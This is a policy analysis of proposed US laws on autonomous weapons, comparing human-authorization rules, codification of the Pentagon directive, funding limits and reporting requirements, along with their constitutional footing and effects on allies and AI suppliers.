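Many advocates want a rule anyone could understand. ARI asks Congress to require, at a minimum, that a human operator decide to engage each target, with enough time and information for genuine judgment. Representative Don Beyer, who introduced a House bill with Tom Barrett in July, put it more simply, saying that machines should never be able to kill people by their own decision. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports his remark and a coalition of faith leaders' April call for meaningful human control.

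The human-control rule is easy to teach, and violations are comparatively easy to investigate because the only question is whether an operator approved the attack. As ARI words it, however, the rule would cover attacks on missiles and drones as well as on people. A ship's crew would have to approve each shot at a missile that might arrive in 30 seconds, and troops defending a base against 50 small drones would have to approve each shot too. The rule would therefore work only with exemptions, and someone would have to predict which defenses need them.

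A human-control statute could obstruct the administration's plan to put interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, its missile defense program for the United States. A long-range missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes, and an interceptor meant to hit it during that time might have to launch almost immediately. If the interceptor chose its own target, it would be an autonomous weapon. Gillibrand's bill exempts the supervised defense of crewed bases and platforms, but that exemption would not cover an interceptor protecting Chicago. Under the directive, the same interceptor would need senior approval, which is much easier to get than an act of Congress.

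An exemption based on the target might last longer than one based on what the weapon protects. Congress could exempt supervised weapons that attack only incoming munitions and uncrewed aircraft, wherever they are. This would cover the orbiting interceptor and the anti-drone gun, but not a gun that fires at piloted planes. Excluding that gun is sensible after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, though commanders at sea would object.

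The flexible standard avoids these problems but forbids very little. When the Pentagon revised the directive, Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). If Congress copied it into law unchanged, the law would not prohibit any particular weapon either. González calls the undefined word "appropriate" a loophole that is likely to make Slotkin's bill meaningless.

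The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has at least some meaning. A commander who launches a drone after studying the area has exercised some judgment, and lawyers could argue about whether it was enough. If software launched the drone with no human involved, it would be very hard to call that an appropriate level of human judgment. Putting the standard in statute would make such an attack illegal under any administration. An attack of this kind was a remote possibility in 2012, but it is less remote now that AI agents can plan and carry out a series of actions.

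The vagueness probably also helps the standard attract votes, because a Republican who wants more autonomous weapons and a Democrat who wants fewer can both support "appropriate" judgment. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* quotes Slotkin as saying that her language would not have entered the committee's base text "if it were a controversial thing".

Senator Slotkin's case for the bill is stricter than its text. In its summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), her office argues that some decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". But the bill's waiver for autonomous weapons depends partly on the merits, because the secretary has to show that the machine's error rate is no higher than a trained operator's. That is a defensible way to regulate weapons, but it doesn't fit the principle, since someone who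 thinks a machine should never choose whom to kill would still object to an accurate one.

The Senate committee's text would make the flexible standard somewhat more specific. Just Security reports that it defines "ultimate human responsibility" to include a commander's or operator's ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force. Because of the "or", officials might argue that supervision alone is enough, although another part of the text requires a way to stop the weapon. A separate section requires regulations that keep the use of force under a clear human chain of command, which would help establish who is accountable for an attack.

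Tsotniashvili considers codifying the directive necessary but insufficient, and fears that without accountability the law would preserve only "the appearance of human control". Just Security's more specific criticism is that the bills do not establish how much time, information and independence an operator needs. This is the best objection to both kinds of rule, because an officer who approves a target every 20 seconds satisfies a strict requirement for approval and probably a flexible one too.

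### Allies, suppliers and the speed of fielding

A statute might make American weapons more acceptable abroad. Tsotniashvili believes Congress is responding partly to allies, who worry about what happens if an autonomous weapon kills civilians and no human clearly made the decision. In June, Senator Gallego's office published questions to the secretary of defense, including whether allies had received briefings on autonomous weapons on their territory. A government that hosts American troops could rely more on a law than on a directive that the next secretary might replace.

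The evidence for this argument is thin, because Tsotniashvili does not name an ally that has asked for a statute. Host governments can also negotiate their own conditions, such as a ban on testing near towns. A law that only repeated "appropriate levels of human judgment" would give them little more than the directive does. The argument is stronger for a specific promise, such as requiring that an operator be able to stop any autonomous weapon based in the host country.

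The argument that a statute would reassure suppliers is stronger. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX have all agreed that the military may use their AI on classified networks for all lawful purposes, according to Responsible Statecraft. Those agreements leave the limits to the law, so a new statute would change what all four companies had agreed to without anyone rewriting a contract. It would bind every supplier, whatever demands each one makes, so none could win business by offering fewer restrictions than its rivals.

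Because Congress is elected, a statute would also address the Pentagon's main complaint about Anthropic, that elected leaders and not a company should decide how the military may fight. But a law that lets the department approve fully autonomous weapons would not satisfy a company that objects to all of them. A statute also would not let a supplier see how the military used its model.

The administration replies that legal requirements slow down weapons that troops need. In a January speech quoted by NOTUS, Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to judge AI models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". Delay can lead to deaths. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and better automatic defenses might have saved them. But the main bills exempt most defenses of that kind from their strictest rules, so the example supports careful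 exemptions more than having no statute.

How much delay a law caused would depend on what it added to the directive. The directive already requires realistic tests and, for some weapons, two rounds of senior approval, so codifying those steps should add little delay. New steps, such as reviews of prototypes, approvals that expire after three years, or certificates for missiles already in service, would add more. The administration could reduce the wait by hiring testers, but its budget would cut the independent testing office instead.

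Speed also depends on whether troops trust the weapon. NOTUS reports that Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish about your role as the decision maker in warfare". It also reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said people need confidence that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". A law requiring good tests could build some of that confidence, but so could a directive requiring the same tests.

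### Congress's rules and the president's command

The Constitution divides control of the military. Article I lets Congress raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for "the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". It also forbids spending that Congress has not approved. Article II makes the president commander in chief. A law on autonomous weapons would regulate the forces, but it could also affect how a commander fights.

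In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), a case about trying a civilian before a military court, Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in a separate opinion that Congress could pass any law essential to fighting a war, except one that interfered with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". His opinion was not the Court's ruling, and it does not settle when a rule about weapons would interfere with the conduct of a campaign.

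When the executive has acted against a statute, the Supreme Court has often sided with Congress. In 1804 it held a navy captain liable for following orders to seize a ship leaving a French port, because Congress had authorized seizing only ships sailing to one. In 1952 the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he defies Congress. In 2006 it rejected President Bush's military commissions at Guantánamo Bay, partly because they did not follow the military code Congress had enacted. The Court has apparently never struck down a statute for interfering with the president's command of the military.

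Executive branch lawyers have claimed wartime powers for the president that Congress cannot limit. In 2002 the Justice Department argued that Congress could no more regulate the interrogation of enemy fighters than direct troops on a battlefield. The department withdrew that opinion two years later. Congress then limited interrogation by statute, and presidents have left the limit in place.

Rules on buying and testing weapons have the strongest legal basis. A president cannot command a weapon that Congress has refused to buy, and that refusal does not overrule any decision in battle. Since the 1980s, federal law has generally kept the largest weapon programs from going beyond a small first production run until they complete realistic tests. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress has also barred the government from using certain companies' products, including those of the Chinese telecommunications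 firms Huawei and ZTE and the AI company DeepSeek.

The administration's objections follow roughly the same line. In its July statement, the White House strongly opposed a ban on spending money to build certain warships in foreign shipyards, but gave only practical reasons. It did raise a constitutional objection to section 903, which would make the Pentagon send Congress plans and analysis 60 days before changing a regional military command. It made no constitutional claim against section 1524 on autonomous weapons, which is unsurprising, because that section only tells the department to write a policy.

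Limits on use in battle are easier to challenge. Suppose Congress has bought a brigade's tank-hunting drones and requires an operator to approve each attack. An enemy armored column is advancing, and jamming has cut the radio links operators need to approve attacks, but the president orders the brigade to launch the drones anyway. Government lawyers would argue that the requirement amounted to Congress directing the conduct of a campaign. Defenders of the law would reply that it set a general rule in advance, as the military code and the interrogation statute do, and left the president free to decide where and when to fight.

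The defenders probably have the better argument as long as the rule is general. Their argument would be weaker if Congress tried to control a particular operation, for example by barring drones from one town. It would also be weaker if the rule left troops unable to defend themselves, because the Supreme Court has recognized since the Civil War that the president may repel an attack without waiting for Congress. An exemption for missile defense therefore makes a strict law more likely to survive a court challenge, in addition to protecting ships.

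Careful drafting could make many limits easier to defend in court. Gillibrand's bill would bar the department from developing, buying, fielding or employing most autonomous weapons. If a court rejected the limit on employing them, the other three could survive. Similarly, Congress could forbid commanders to let a drone pick new targets after it loses contact, or it could bar the department from buying drones that can do so. The second version has nearly the same effect, but it regulates what the military buys rather than how commanders fight.

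Courts might never settle the matter, because few people could bring a suit. A president can sign a bill and announce that he will interpret some sections in line with his powers as commander in chief. The Obama administration argued in 2014 that giving Congress 30 days' notice before the Guantánamo prisoner exchange would have interfered with the president's duty to protect Americans abroad. But constitutional objections do not always lead a president to bypass a law. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy S. 2296* (2025), the White House raised "significant policy and constitutional concerns" about the Senate's previous defense bill, and a negotiated version became law that December.

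### Four designs for a statute

Congress could codify the directive, require human authorization with exemptions, withhold funding, or only require reports. The table shows how each option would apply to the Phalanx and to the brigade's drone, which attacks any armored vehicle it recognizes.

| Design | Phalanx on a crewed ship | The brigade's drone | Constitutional footing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
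| Codify the directive | Exempt from senior review | Legal after two approvals | Firm for reviews and tests | "Appropriate" stays undefined |
| Require human authorization, with exemptions | Legal under an exemption | Illegal unless an operator approves each attack | Firm for design, weaker for use in battle | Exemptions go out of date, and approval can be nominal |
| Withhold funds | Unaffected if the limit names other weapons | The Army cannot buy it until it meets Congress's condition | Firmest | A software update may cost almost nothing |
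| Require reports only | Unaffected | Legal | Firm | Nothing happens unless Congress acts |

**Codifying the directive** would cause the least disruption, since the Pentagon already has the offices and procedures. Its main benefit would be to stop this or a later administration from dropping the senior review or widening the exemptions. Congress would have to copy the procedures as well as the phrase about human judgment, because the directive works mainly through its rules on who must approve a weapon and what the tests must show. Congress should also decide which waivers to keep, because if the department still controlled the exemptions, it could use them to avoid the standard.

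Of the four designs, **requiring human authorization** would change the most. It is the only one that would ban the brigade's drone from attacking on its own and that matches what most Americans polled said they wanted. It would also do the most harm if Congress got the exemptions wrong. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by applying the rule first to weapons that target people, which raise the strongest moral objections and aren't used for missile defense. They would still need to require that officers have enough time and independent information for each decision, or officers could comply by clicking through a list.

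**Withholding funds** has worked against a weapon before. In September 1985 the Air Force destroyed a satellite with a missile launched from an F-15 fighter. That December, Congress barred spending on further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union refrained from such tests. The Air Force canceled the program in 1988. Congress could do the same with the brigade's drone, paying for a test batch and withholding the remaining funds until independent testers report how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

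Funding limits work less well for controlling software. The Army could buy 10,000 drones that wait for an operator's approval and later remove that limit with an update that costs almost nothing. Congress could forbid the use of any funds to operate the drones in that mode, but this would again restrict their use in battle and raise the same constitutional problem. Drafters would also have to check which funds the limit covered, because the administration's 2027 budget combines ordinary defense spending with mandatory funds, which Congress can provide through separate laws. A limit on the money in one act would not cover money provided by another.

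**Requiring only reports** would meet the least resistance but have the least effect. Congress has added to its reporting rules in each of the last three defense policy acts, and could do so again. It could learn which stricter rule would work from more detailed reports, which could include test results, the number of targets each officer reviews in an hour, and any civilians killed. But a report on the brigade's drone might arrive after the drone had been in combat, and the committees would then be deciding whether to take it away from troops who were using it.
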